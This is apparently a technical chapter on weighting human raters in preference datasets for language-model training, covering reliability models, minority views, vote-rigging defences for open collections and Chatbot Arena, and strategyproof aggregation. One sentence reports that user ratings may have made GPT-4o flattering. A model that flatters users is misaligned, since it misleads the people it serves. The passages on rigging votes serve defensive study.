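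Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, set out the method for preference labels that allow ties. Each rater has a three-by-three table, instead of a single accuracy, with the probability of each label for each true state (A better, B better or a tie). The table can describe a rater who calls everything a tie to avoid committing, but it has six independent numbers, which is a lot to estimate from 20 labels. Each round fits the observed labels at least as well as the one before, but the procedure can settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution overall.

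### Learning from comparisons with a single label

Dawid and Skene's method needs several raters on the same comparison, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. Models based on the Bradley–Terry formula avoid this requirement by estimating a score for each answer along with each rater's reliability. The scores make it possible to compare raters who judged different pairs.

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues proposed in 2013, assumes that a rater reports the Bradley–Terry preference with probability q and the opposite preference otherwise. If gap is A's score minus B's and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), then

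P(rater prefers A) = q × σ(gap) + (1 − q) × σ(−gap)

A random clicker has a q of 0.5 and a saboteur has a q of 0. Another model multiplies the gap by the rater's competence β, much like the effort model that Liu and colleagues used for gold questions:

P(rater prefers A) = σ(β × gap)

Here a fully competent rater has a β of 1, a random clicker 0 and a saboteur −1.

The two formulas model different kinds of rater error. At a gap of 1, a Crowd-BT rater with a q of 0.75 and a rater with a β of 0.5 both pick the better answer about 62% of the time. At a gap of 4, the Crowd-BT rater picks it 74% of the time and the other rater 88%. Crowd-BT suits raters who sometimes click without reading, because they make mistakes even on obvious pairs, while scaling the gap suits raters who read everything but miss small differences.

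In both models, the labels alone don't determine the direction of the scores. In the scaled model, the labels depend only on β times the gap, so they stay equally likely if we double every score and halve every competence, or if we reverse the sign of every score and every competence. In the reversed solution, honest raters appear to be saboteurs and the worst answers have the highest scores. Training a language model on those scores would teach it to write bad answers.

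The developer can fix the scale by convention, for example by requiring the scores to have a standard spread, but fixing the sign requires an assumption about the raters. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) assume in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. Their method, which they tested on robot control, starts with all scores at zero, so the early updates treat everyone about equally and the larger group determines the sign. In simulations with a reliable majority, the method found the right sign about 99% of the time. Since each label contributes to those early updates, a few adversaries who label heavily could outweigh a larger number of reliable raters.

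### BoRaEM, step by step

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the scaled model with an algorithm called BoRaEM. It works as follows:

1. Set every score to 0 and every worker's competence to 0.8.
2. For each comparison, multiply the worker's competence by the winner's score minus the loser's. Call the result g and calculate c = tanh(g/2) / (2g), or 0.25 if g is 0.
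3. Hold the competences fixed and update the scores by solving a set of linear equations, in which each comparison has a weight of β² × c.
4. Hold the scores fixed and update each worker's competence.
5. Alternate steps 3 and 4 several times. Shift the scores so that they average zero, rescale them to a standard spread and adjust the competences to match.
6. Return to step 2 until the fit barely improves.

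Step 2 replaces the logistic curve for each comparison with a parabola, and c sets the parabola's curvature. With parabolas, steps 3 and 4 have exact solutions that the algorithm can compute directly. Shejole and colleagues print the competence update before the score update, but with all scores at zero, that formula would give every worker a competence of zero, so a programmer has to update the scores first.

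The formula in step 4 is

β = ½ × Σd / (Σ(c × d²) + 1)

where d is the score of the answer the worker chose minus the score of the one they rejected, and the sums run over that worker's comparisons. The 1 comes from a prior that pulls competences towards zero. Suppose a worker with a current competence of 0.8 has judged ten pairs, each with a gap of 1. If they chose the higher-scored answer eight times, the new value is 0.89. Five times gives 0 and twice gives −0.89. A worker who has judged only two such pairs and chose the higher-scored answer both times gets 0.68. Without the prior, those two labels would give them a competence of 2.1.

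Shejole and colleagues prove that each round of fitting ends close to the best solution for that round, but the theorem covers only scores within 0.1 of zero. Even if the best item scored 0.1 and the worst scored -0.1, the best would beat the worst only 55% of the time. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem for realistic gaps between items' scores.

### What BoRaEM gained on real data

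Shejole and colleagues tested the algorithm on two datasets with known answers, neither of which involves language-model output. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 photographs, judging which of two faces was older. In Passage, 624 workers made 11,763 comparisons of 472 texts, judging which of two was harder to read. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that the final scores put in the right order.

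| Method | FaceAge accuracy | FaceAge running time | Passage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 0.9 seconds | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 138 seconds | 70.02% |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 83 seconds | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 6.6 seconds | 69.59% |

HBTL, from 2020, uses the same formula as BoRaEM but approaches the solution in small steps. The two are almost equally accurate, so BoRaEM's main advantage is speed.

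On FaceAge, estimating every worker's competence improved accuracy over plain Bradley–Terry by only 0.2 points. The dataset already excluded workers who had failed gold questions about faces with a large age difference, so the weights had fewer bad labels to correct. On Passage, the gain was 1.6 points for BoRaEM and 2.0 for Crowd-BT. The original Passage study doesn't specify how spammers were handled, so weaker filtering may explain the larger gain, but the tasks also differ in difficulty and size. A developer who already screens workers with good gold questions should expect little improvement from reliability weights.

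The weights matter much more when many bad workers remain. Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to FaceAge until spammers made up 44.4% of all workers, and gave each one about as many comparisons as a real worker. The spammers chose at random, always chose the same side of the screen, or reversed the correct answer, and one test mixed all three types equally. BoRaEM and HBTL held up best, Crowd-BT did somewhat worse, and plain Bradley–Terry deteriorated badly.

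As in the earlier example of an organised group, saboteurs do more damage to an unweighted model than random clickers do. If honest workers' choices imply a gap of 1, a 44.4% share of random clickers reduces the fitted gap to about 0.53, while the same share of saboteurs reduces it to 0.10. A model that gives saboteurs a negative competence recovers the information in their labels. But the artificial spammers were easy to recognise because each followed a single rule throughout.

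### Too many raters with too few labels

Reliability estimates get worse when the same number of labels is spread across more people. In one simulation, Shejole and colleagues kept the total at 25,000 comparisons of 200 items and increased the number of workers from 500 to 8,000, cutting the average from 50 labels per worker to about three. Every method became less accurate, and Crowd-BT's accuracy fell faster than BoRaEM's.

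That simulation drew competences evenly from −1 to 1, so on average the saboteurs cancelled out the honest workers and left almost no signal for plain Bradley–Terry to use. In simulations without saboteurs, plain Bradley–Terry did better than BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT when data were sparse, because it has fewer parameters to estimate and ignoring differences in competence then causes less error than estimating them badly.

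The volunteers in the running example give 20 labels each. Even if the developer could mark every label right or wrong, a volunteer who is right 80% of the time would get 14 or fewer correct about one time in five, and 18 or more about as often. A score of 14 gives a log-odds weight of 0.85 and a score of 18 gives 2.20, so luck alone can make one volunteer count 2.6 times as much as an equally good one. A strong prior reduces these differences. The developer can also estimate a single reliability for each recruitment channel and apply it to everyone recruited that way.

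### Weights inside language-model training

A developer can use these estimates to clean the labels before training or to change how strongly each label affects the model. Huang and colleagues do both by replacing the raters' votes on each pair with the most probable answer, dropping probable ties, and reducing the weight of contested pairs in DPO.

Their formula starts from the raters' agreement, with more reliable raters counting for more, and turns it into a number s between 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. The training weight is

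weight = ½ × (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

where λ controls how sharply the weight rises. If λ is 0.5 and the raters are equally reliable, a three-to-two vote gets a weight of 0.53, a four-to-one vote 0.75 and a unanimous vote 0.98. An even split gives a weight of 0.5 whatever λ is, so a unanimous pair can never count more than twice as much as an evenly divided one. Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard training, but a developer who wants to nearly ignore contested pairs would need a different formula.

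Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate reliability during training. Their method, also called latent collective preference optimisation, compares each label with the prediction of the language model that is learning from it. If p is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice, and r is the rater's estimated reliability, the probability that the label is correct is

w = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

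The training step weights the label by w and its opposite by 1 − w. A rater's reliability is the average w of their labels, and the software updates this average slightly after each batch.

For a rater with a reliability of 0.9, w is about 0.9 early in training, when p is near 0.5. If the model later gives the rater's choice only a 5% chance, w falls to 0.32. Ordinary DPO would then pull the score gap towards this label in proportion to 0.95, the size of the model's error. Here the pull is proportional to w − p, or about 0.27. Cao and colleagues describe training on very doubtful labels as moving in the opposite direction. When w is recalculated at each step, that happens only if the rater's reliability is below one half. Above one half, a very doubtful label still pulls the model towards itself, but weakly.

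They added the method to DPO and three similar training methods and tested it on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It improved every result. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. With DPO on the smaller model, Mistral 7B, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 5.4 points.

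These results don't test rater weighting. The training data did not identify raters, so the method treated all labels as one person's and estimated a single reliability. It could therefore only reduce the influence of labels that disagreed with the model's own predictions. The 7-point gain also depends on the settings. With other starting reliabilities or update speeds, the same model scored 30.1% to 33.4%, still better than plain DPO but well short of 35.5%.

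In a separate experiment with two simulated raters, the researchers added more and more wrong labels to one rater's data and left the other's alone. The estimates followed the true reliabilities closely. The errors were random, as the formula assumes. Cao and colleagues also report gains on MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair, which is closer to what a developer with a real crowd would have.

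The method can reinforce the model's biases because it uses the model's own predictions to help judge which labels are correct. If the model has learned to prefer long answers, the method will begin to treat raters who choose short ones as less reliable.

### Inferring attention from choices between two models

Chatbot users present a harder case, because the developer can't put gold questions into their conversations or ask them to repeat a judgement. Cai and Li propose showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often than careless ones do. If m is the rate at which attentive people choose the stronger model, and a is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

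P(user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + a × (m − ½)

If fully attentive users choose the stronger model 74% of the time, one with 50 labels chooses it about 37 times, while a random clicker chooses it about 25 times. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then estimates each user's level, without using the text of the answers.

As with scores and competences, the labels don't determine both attentiveness and m. A user with an attentiveness of 1 and an m of 60% chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and an m of 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating m by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of pairs. With 50 such labels, the standard error of the estimate would be about six percentage points.

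The researchers tested the method with 400 simulated users who gave 50 labels each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, once on all the labels and once on labels from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. On one set of prompts, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version from 63% to 67% when 80% of users were almost fully attentive and the rest mostly careless, and from 58% to 64% when attentiveness varied more smoothly. On a second set of prompts, filtering raised the win rate by six points in the first case and one point in the second.

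The difference between the two answering models was crucial:

| Rate of choosing the stronger model (m) | Win rate, all users | Win rate, inferred attentive users | Win rate, truly attentive users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When both answers come from the same model, m is 50%, so attentive and careless users look alike and filtering achieves nothing. A very large difference in quality between the answers makes careless users easier to spot, but the weaker answers may then be too poor to be of much use in training. It also means showing real users many answers that the developer knows are worse.

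The method can misjudge real users too. Suppose someone asks only simple questions, which both models answer about equally well, and picks the stronger model 55% of the time after reading carefully. If m is 74% for users in general, the formula estimates this person's attentiveness at about 0.2. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic or taking the prompts into account, which requires more data on each group.

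### Reliability weights from a pattern of agreement

If every rater judges every pair, a developer can calculate rater weights without fitting scores. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) records each choice as +1 or −1 and measures how strongly every two raters' choices vary together. Two good raters with independent errors tend to agree because both are usually right. The leading eigenvector of the resulting table gives each rater a weight.

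In simulations of 7, 11 or 15 users teaching a robot to walk, these weights produced fewer errors than majority voting in about 90% of crowds. The improvement was usually less than four percentage points. The method requires everyone to label every pair, so it is unsuitable for a large open collection, though it could work on a small shared set.

Chhan and colleagues also used the weights to look for disagreement about goals. They simulated 11 users who wanted a robot to run forward and four who wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the 11 had positive weights and the four had weights around or below zero. The four made mistakes like everyone else, but their weights were low mainly because they wanted something different. With 150 users, 40 of whom preferred jumping, the software found two groups in the weights and combined each group's votes separately, with about 1% error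 for the minority and none for the majority.

### When disagreement is not error

All of these methods treat departures from the estimated consensus as mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives an idea of how many labels this assumption affects. It counts a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, another dataset with several raters per pair, diverged.

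Those shares do not measure how much of the disagreement comes from real differences in taste. If three raters each pick the better answer 90% of the time and err independently, at least one will disagree with the others on 27% of pairs, even if all three have identical tastes. Excluding pairs where raters had only a slight preference removes some marginal cases, but raters can also make confident mistakes.

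In a simple example of genuine disagreement, 70 of 100 raters prefer short answers and 30 prefer detailed ones. In half of the pairs, one answer is plainly better, and each rater chooses it 95% of the time. In the other half, the answers differ only in length, and each rater chooses the length they prefer 95% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's method would take the majority's choice as the truth. The 70 raters would have an estimated accuracy of 95% and a log-odds weight of 2.94. The other 30 would be counted as right on 95% of the plain pairs and 5% of the length pairs, for an average of 50% and a weight of zero. The method would therefore treat these careful, consistent raters like people who click at random, and discard their good judgements on the plain pairs as well.

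Reliability weights raise the share of labels favouring the short answer on a length pair from 68% to 95%, and the corresponding score gap from 0.75 to 2.94, so a divided crowd looks almost unanimous. If length pairs made up three-quarters of the data, the minority's estimated accuracy would fall to 27.5% and their weight would become negative. Each vote for a detailed answer would then count towards the short one. Population weights can't undo this, because multiplying a reliability weight of zero by a population weight still gives zero.

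Weighting raters by their estimated reliability is useful when the minority is wrong about a fact. But if the raters are supposed to represent the public, this method removes the minority views that the developer recruited them to express.

Before accepting a low reliability estimate, a developer can tell such a minority from spammers by showing raters some items twice. In the example, members of the minority would repeat their own choice about 90% of the time, and random clickers 50% of the time.

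### Keeping a minority in the data

One option is to train a separate reward model for each group. This preserves both tastes in full, but the developer has to know who belongs to which group. Raters are easy to sort if they follow their group's taste 95% of the time. If they follow it only 60% of the time, ten labels on relevant pairs would put about 27% of them in the wrong group. Each model also has fewer labels to learn from, so a minority model trained on 30% of the data would have about 1.8 times the statistical error of a model trained on everything. The developer must then decide how to combine the models or which users get which one.

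A calibrated ensemble is a set of reward models whose combined predictions preserve the division among raters, so when it predicts 68% for an answer, about 68% of raters choose it. Training and running five models takes about five times as much compute as one, and checking calibration requires several labels on at least some pairs. If each model trains on a random sample of the same crowd, all five will predict about 68%, and it is easy to mistake the models' agreement for agreement among raters. The prediction is also the same whether raters are split into two firm camps or are all unsure.

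A developer can anchor reliability estimates to trusted labels by fixing the correct answers for some pairs and letting the algorithm estimate the rest. Shejole and colleagues note that Crowd-BT was designed to take its first reliability estimates from gold questions, and Cai and Li use expert labels to estimate m. Trusted labels also determine the sign of the scores, so the developer doesn't have to assume that most raters are honest.

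The choice of anchors matters as much as their number. If the trusted pool prefers short answers and supplies anchors on length, the 30 raters will again look unreliable. If the developer instead estimates reliability only on pairs where one answer is clearly better, and applies those weights to all pairs, both groups get 95% accuracy and equal weight, and the length pairs keep their 68% to 32% split. This assumes that raters who are careful on clear pairs are equally careful on contested ones, which the developer can partly check by repeating items. It also requires enough clear pairs from each rater to estimate accuracy, which volunteers with 20 labels each don't provide.

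## Protecting an open collection against manipulation

People running a deliberate campaign can answer clear comparisons honestly to pass the gold questions and earn a high reliability weight, then slant their labels on the one contested subject they care about. Their errors don't average out, because they all point the same way. One person may also hold many accounts, which makes a single opinion look like agreement among many raters. All this makes a campaign harder to spot than the artificial saboteurs in Shejole and colleagues' tests.

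Labels can also be slanted without an organised campaign. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users may have helped make GPT-4o flattering in April 2025, and defences against attackers would not have removed those ratings.

### How many dishonest votes it takes

Most of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a collaboration between the site's developers and researchers from Google and several universities, simulated manipulation on an offline copy of the site. Moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 dishonest votes, depending on the model and the direction. Models near the bottom of the ranking had fewer honest votes, and moving them up a few places took about 30% as many dishonest ones.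 *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) ran simulations on about 1.7 million real votes and found that hundreds of new votes could raise a model's rank.

Both teams warned the site in 2024. Its operators replied, in a note printed in the first team's paper, that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, though attempts may have gone unnoticed. The vote counts don't apply directly to training data, because a reward model scores texts instead of ranking named models. But they suggest that a small campaign can matter in a very large dataset when the honest votes are almost evenly balanced.

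### Entry costs and caps

The researchers who worked with Chatbot Arena express the cost of a campaign as

cost = accounts needed × price of an account + labels needed × cost of a label + preparation

The number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of labels required divided by the number allowed per account, rounded up. Without any defences, one account is enough, and the estimated total cost of an attack is about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. Chatbot Arena already had some protection, so attacking it would have cost more.

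A site can make fake accounts harder to create by requiring proof of identity at login, such as an email address, a social media profile or a phone number. Most honest contributors already have one, while a manipulation campaign has to obtain many. But honest contributors lose some privacy, and researchers warn that they may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. Some may stop labelling sensitive subjects.

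A CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop automated programs, makes each label take more effort to submit, including for honest volunteers. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that Chatbot Arena's bot checks did not stop a small live test.

A cap on labels per account forces a campaign to obtain more accounts. In one version of the running example, 100 very active volunteers supply half of the crowd's 200,000 labels. If the cap doesn't apply to the trained pool, the example can be extended to a campaign that wants to supply a fifth of all labels and pays $2 per account.

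| Cap per account | Honest labels left | Labels the campaign needs | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240,000 | 60,000 | 1 | $2 |
| 1,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 | 60 | $120 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 37,500 | 375 | $750 |
| 20 | 142,000 | 35,500 | 1,775 | $3,550 |

A tight cap on labels per account also removes honest labels, so the campaign needs fewer labels of its own. But lowering the cap from 100 to 20 removes only another 8,000 honest labels, while forcing the campaign to obtain almost five times as many accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests basing the cap on ordinary use, such as the median. A cap at the median would limit about half of all honest users, so a developer who depends on enthusiasts may prefer a higher cap.

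A few thousand dollars would not deter a company that expects to profit from the result. The researchers accept that a rich opponent could hire many real people to vote, and that the defences can only make this more expensive.

### Random assignment and hidden names

Most campaigns care about only a few of the prompts. Suppose a campaign's subject makes up 2% of the prompts and each account can submit at most 20 labels. If volunteers choose what to label, the campaign can supply a fifth of the labels on its subject with 710 labels from 36 accounts. If software assigns the pairs at random, only one in 50 of the campaign's labels falls on that subject, so the campaign again needs 35,500 labels from 1,775 accounts.

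Honest volunteers lose the freedom to choose what they judge. A nurse who would gladly judge medical answers may leave after a series of poems and recipes. As a compromise, volunteers could pick a broad field and receive random pairs within it. If the field covers a tenth of all prompts, the campaign needs 178 accounts.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, but the site chooses the two models at random. Min and colleagues calculate that, with over 190 models, each appears in about 1% of comparisons. In the other team's simulation, raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, but casting them required submitting about 206,000 prompts, which gives the operator far more activity to limit or investigate. Random pairing was less of an obstacle to some of the campaigns that Min and colleagues simulated.

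Hiding the models' names until after the vote places almost no burden on honest contributors. It makes it harder to favour one company's model, but raters may still recognise a model from its text. Researchers who worked with Chatbot Arena could tell with over 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a particular model, for most of the models they tested. Hidden names also don't protect against a campaign to favour certain content, such as a position on gun control, because raters can still see what each answer says.

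### Waiting before using new labels

A developer can keep a new account's labels out of training until the account is a few weeks old or has a record of good work. If the developer finds a manipulation campaign during that time, its labels have not yet influenced the model. The people running the campaign also have to keep their accounts active for longer.

The evidence for such a delay is thin because the two leaderboard teams concentrated on other defences. Chatbot Arena's operator, now called Arena, has a comparable rule for models. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. If those votes were cast before the model's public release, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

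Delaying a person's influence until they have done a set amount of work hurts occasional contributors most. If labels count only after a person has given 50, the volunteers in the running example who give 20 each have no influence. A waiting period measured in days is fairer to them but slows down the collection.

### Looking for unusual voting

Chatbot Arena compared each user's votes with past voting patterns and told users apart by IP address, so people who share an address, as in an office or university, can look like a single voter with an unusual voting pattern.

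The researchers who worked with the site describe a formal version of this comparison. The operator uses past votes to estimate how often ordinary users choose each model, then calculates how probable a user's votes would be if that user were ordinary. It also simulates many ordinary users and flags anyone whose votes are less probable than those of 99% of the simulated users. By design, the test also flags about 1% of honest users, or about 100 of 10,000 volunteers. Honest users with unusual tastes are more likely to be flagged.

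In simulations, the test caught crude campaigns but missed voters who imitated the public ranking. The researchers then added random errors to the published scores to help detect these imitators. Larger errors improved detection but made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone. A developer that keeps its preference data private avoids this tradeoff, because outsiders can't see the pattern they would have to imitate.

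Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- Suspending users who made the same choice 100 times in a row removed about 80% of the benefit of one simple campaign. Few honest people would notice this rule, but a campaign that varied its votes escaped it.
- The statistical test worked against some campaigns. When one of them partly imitated ordinary voters, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the campaign lost less than 15% of its effect.
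- Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results reduced the gain from the strongest campaigns from nine or ten places to six or seven.

Filtering out votes that contradict past results also discards many honest votes. If past votes imply that model A beats model B 75% of the time, a filter with a 70% threshold discards every vote for B. A's recorded share then rises from 75% to 100%, although a quarter of honest voters preferred B. In preference data, the same filter would remove minority preferences and make early mistakes harder to correct.

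No published test shows how well identity checks and caps have worked on the live Chatbot Arena site. When the 2025 research appeared, the site already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and was adding a login. Arena's 2026 policy doesn't mention accounts, caps or vote fraud. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, says that the company may adjust how often models appear for the sake of "leaderboard integrity", but doesn't explain how.

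### Checking the crowd against trusted labels

Before training, a developer can have trusted raters label a random sample of the crowd's pairs and compare the two sets of labels. In the earlier example, a campaign with a fifth of the labels lowered answer A's share from 73% to 58%. With 200 trusted labels on similar pairs, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a 15-point shift would be easy to detect. But if the campaign affects only 2% of the prompts, it moves the overall average by 0.3 points. The developer therefore has to sample sensitive subjects separately.

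A large gap between the crowd's labels and the trusted pool's doesn't prove a manipulation campaign, since honest volunteers may disagree with the trusted pool. A developer who discards the crowd's labels whenever there is a large gap gives up the main benefit of opening the collection. It is safer to look for other evidence first, such as many accounts that appeared at the same time.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, worked out how far a few trusted ratings can go when most raters are unreliable. In their setting, raters give items scores between 0 and 1. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the rest may collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The manager wants to find the best items, which make up a fraction β of the total, and accepts an average quality up to ε below that of the true best. With as many raters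 as items, this succeeds with at least 99% probability if

ratings per rater ≥ constant × 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

trusted ratings ≥ constant × log(1 / (α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²)

Neither requirement grows with the size of the collection, but if there are more items than raters, each rater's share of the work increases in proportion.

The method relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing about which items are best. If they make up a fraction α of all raters, they form a group of that size with similar ratings, and at most 1/α separate groups can be that large. Two raters seldom score the same items, so an algorithm first estimates the missing ratings from patterns that many raters share. The manager's own ratings then show which group to trust. Without the manager's ratings, a dishonest majority could produce ratings as consistent as the honest ones, and the data would not be enough to tell them apart.

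The theorem requires reliable raters to make independent errors. They may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, but when the manager thinks one item is much better than another, they must on average think so too. Software has to assign the items at random and limit how many each person rates. The manager's ratings must come last, so that dishonest raters can't adapt to them.

The formulas describe how the number of ratings grows, but their constants are unknown. Setting the constants to 1 gives a rough idea of the scale. If a quarter of raters are reliable, half of the items are wanted and ε is 0.1, the manager must provide about 880 ratings and each rater must provide 1.28 million. Steinhardt and colleagues think the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary. They hope someone can prove a better formula, which would give about 550 ratings per rater.

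More fake accounts lower α. Halving α multiplies the number of ratings needed from each rater by eight, but raises the number needed from the manager by only about 16% in this example. Trusted ratings therefore supplement entry costs and caps rather than replace them. The theorem also covers only scores for single items, not comparisons, and assumes one standard of quality. If honest raters fall into two camps, the method keeps the camp that agrees with the manager.

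### Rules that remove the reason to misreport

An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains that averaging fails this test. Suppose five people say how warm an assistant's tone should be, and their honest answers are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The mean is 50. If the last person says 100 instead of 70, the mean rises to 56, closer to the 70 they want. The median stays at 50, and they could move it only by giving a number below 50, which would lower it.

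Standard preference training has the same weakness as the mean. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), a rater can always gain more by exaggerating further. Although a single label can't show how strong a preference is, raters can exaggerate its strength over a series of labels. For example, someone who would honestly choose short answers 73% of the time can choose them every time, and the reward model will infer a much stronger preference.

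*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one rater can gain at another's expense by misreporting their preferences. Suppose Rater 1 cares only about accuracy and Rater 2 only about warmth. Behaviour A offers half a unit of each, while B offers three-quarters of a unit of accuracy and no warmth. If both raters report honestly, A has the higher combined score, 1 to 0.75. If Rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Rater 1 then gains a quarter of a unit of accuracy, and Rater 2 loses the half unit of warmth that A offered. In the worst case, one such rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

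Completely removing the incentive to manipulate can greatly reduce the average benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. They conclude that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or 2.5% for 40 raters. This is a worst case, and a rule may do much better when raters mostly agree.

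One proposed method, which is only approximately strategyproof, estimates separately how much each rater values each feature of an answer, such as accuracy or warmth, and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. The proof assumes that a rater's score is a weighted sum of known features, and that the system can vary each feature independently. In practice, a system may be unable to make its answers warmer without also making them longer.

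Quadrupling the number of labels per rater halves the possible gain from lying. The bound on lost quality has two parts. One shrinks as the number of raters grows, while the other is proportional to k / √n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of labels per rater. The value of k / √n is about 1.3 for 40 trained raters with 1,000 labels each, and about 2,200 for 10,000 volunteers with 20 labels each. The guarantee may therefore be useful for a trained pool, but not for an open crowd.

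A median also loses accuracy when everyone is honest. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) calls the extra error the "price of strategyproofness". If honest errors follow a normal curve, a median needs about 57% more ratings than a mean to reach the same precision. A median also doesn't reflect how strongly the minority disagrees. If 60% of raters want a warmth of 10 and 40% want 90, the mean is 42 but the median is 10.

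Other researchers settle for weaker protection. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits but does not eliminate what groups can gain from misreporting. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to reward honest workers with more influence or pay over many rounds. Most volunteers in an open collection don't stay long enough for such a reward to matter.

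Strategyproof rules also depend on each rater having only one vote. If a campaign controls a fifth of the accounts and always reports the highest value, the median moves from the middle of the honest answers to a point above 62.5% of them. A developer who uses a median still has to make extra accounts hard to obtain.

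## How crowd labels compare with expert labels

A developer who checks a crowd against trusted labels assumes that the trusted labels are better. Researchers test this assumption by counting how often labels match a reference answer, measuring how often raters agree with one another, or training a model on the labels and seeing how well it performs. The same raters can do well on one test and badly on another.

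### Why the tests can disagree

Suppose a developer collects labels on pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 70% of the pairs. One group of raters reads nothing and always picks the longer answer. A second group reads everything, but each rater makes random mistakes on 30% of the pairs.

Both groups of raters match the correct answer 70% of the time. Raters in the first group, who read nothing, always agree with one another, while two raters from the second group agree on only 58% of pairs. The first group therefore looks far better when raters are judged by agreement.

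That result reverses when the labels are used to train a reward model. A model trained on the first group's labels learns to prefer longer answers, so it will be wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. The second group's mistakes follow no pattern, so with enough labels a model can learn what makes an answer good and become more accurate than any of the raters.

### Two experts and two crowdworkers on the same pairs

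MultiPref, a dataset drawn mostly from real chatbot requests, allows a direct comparison of crowd and expert labels for general conversation. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the four raters worked independently and judged helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference.

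*Diverging Preferences* reports that all of MultiPref's raters came from Prolific, and that the organisers used education to decide who counted as an expert. MultiPref's experts are therefore crowdworkers with relevant qualifications, and they differ much less from the other raters than hospital physicians do from the public. *Diverging Preferences* counts 189 raters, while Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) count 227 in *ResponseRank*.

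*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared expert labels with crowdworker labels. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. When two raters split, their group has no majority, so the results depend heavily on how the analyst breaks ties. Depending on the tie-breaking rule, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons.

Jha therefore relied on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner.

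Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum, because unanimous comparisons are likely to be easier. But chance could produce a similar figure even if experts and crowdworkers had identical standards. Suppose there are no ties and each of the four raters independently picks the better answer 82% of the time. Any two of them then agree on about 70% of answer pairs, an ordinary rate for this work. When the first two raters agree with each other and so do the last two, the two sides prefer opposite answers about 9% of the time. The figure is higher if some answer pairs are easier than others but overall agreement stays the same.

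To check whether expertise causes the disagreement, an analyst could regroup the four raters into two mixed teams, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If the mixed teams contradict each other as often as experts contradict crowdworkers, expertise isn't the cause. Jha does not report this comparison, but gives a similar one from MT-Bench, an older set of chatbot comparisons. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited gave different verdicts on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%. These two groups of qualified people differed about as much as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

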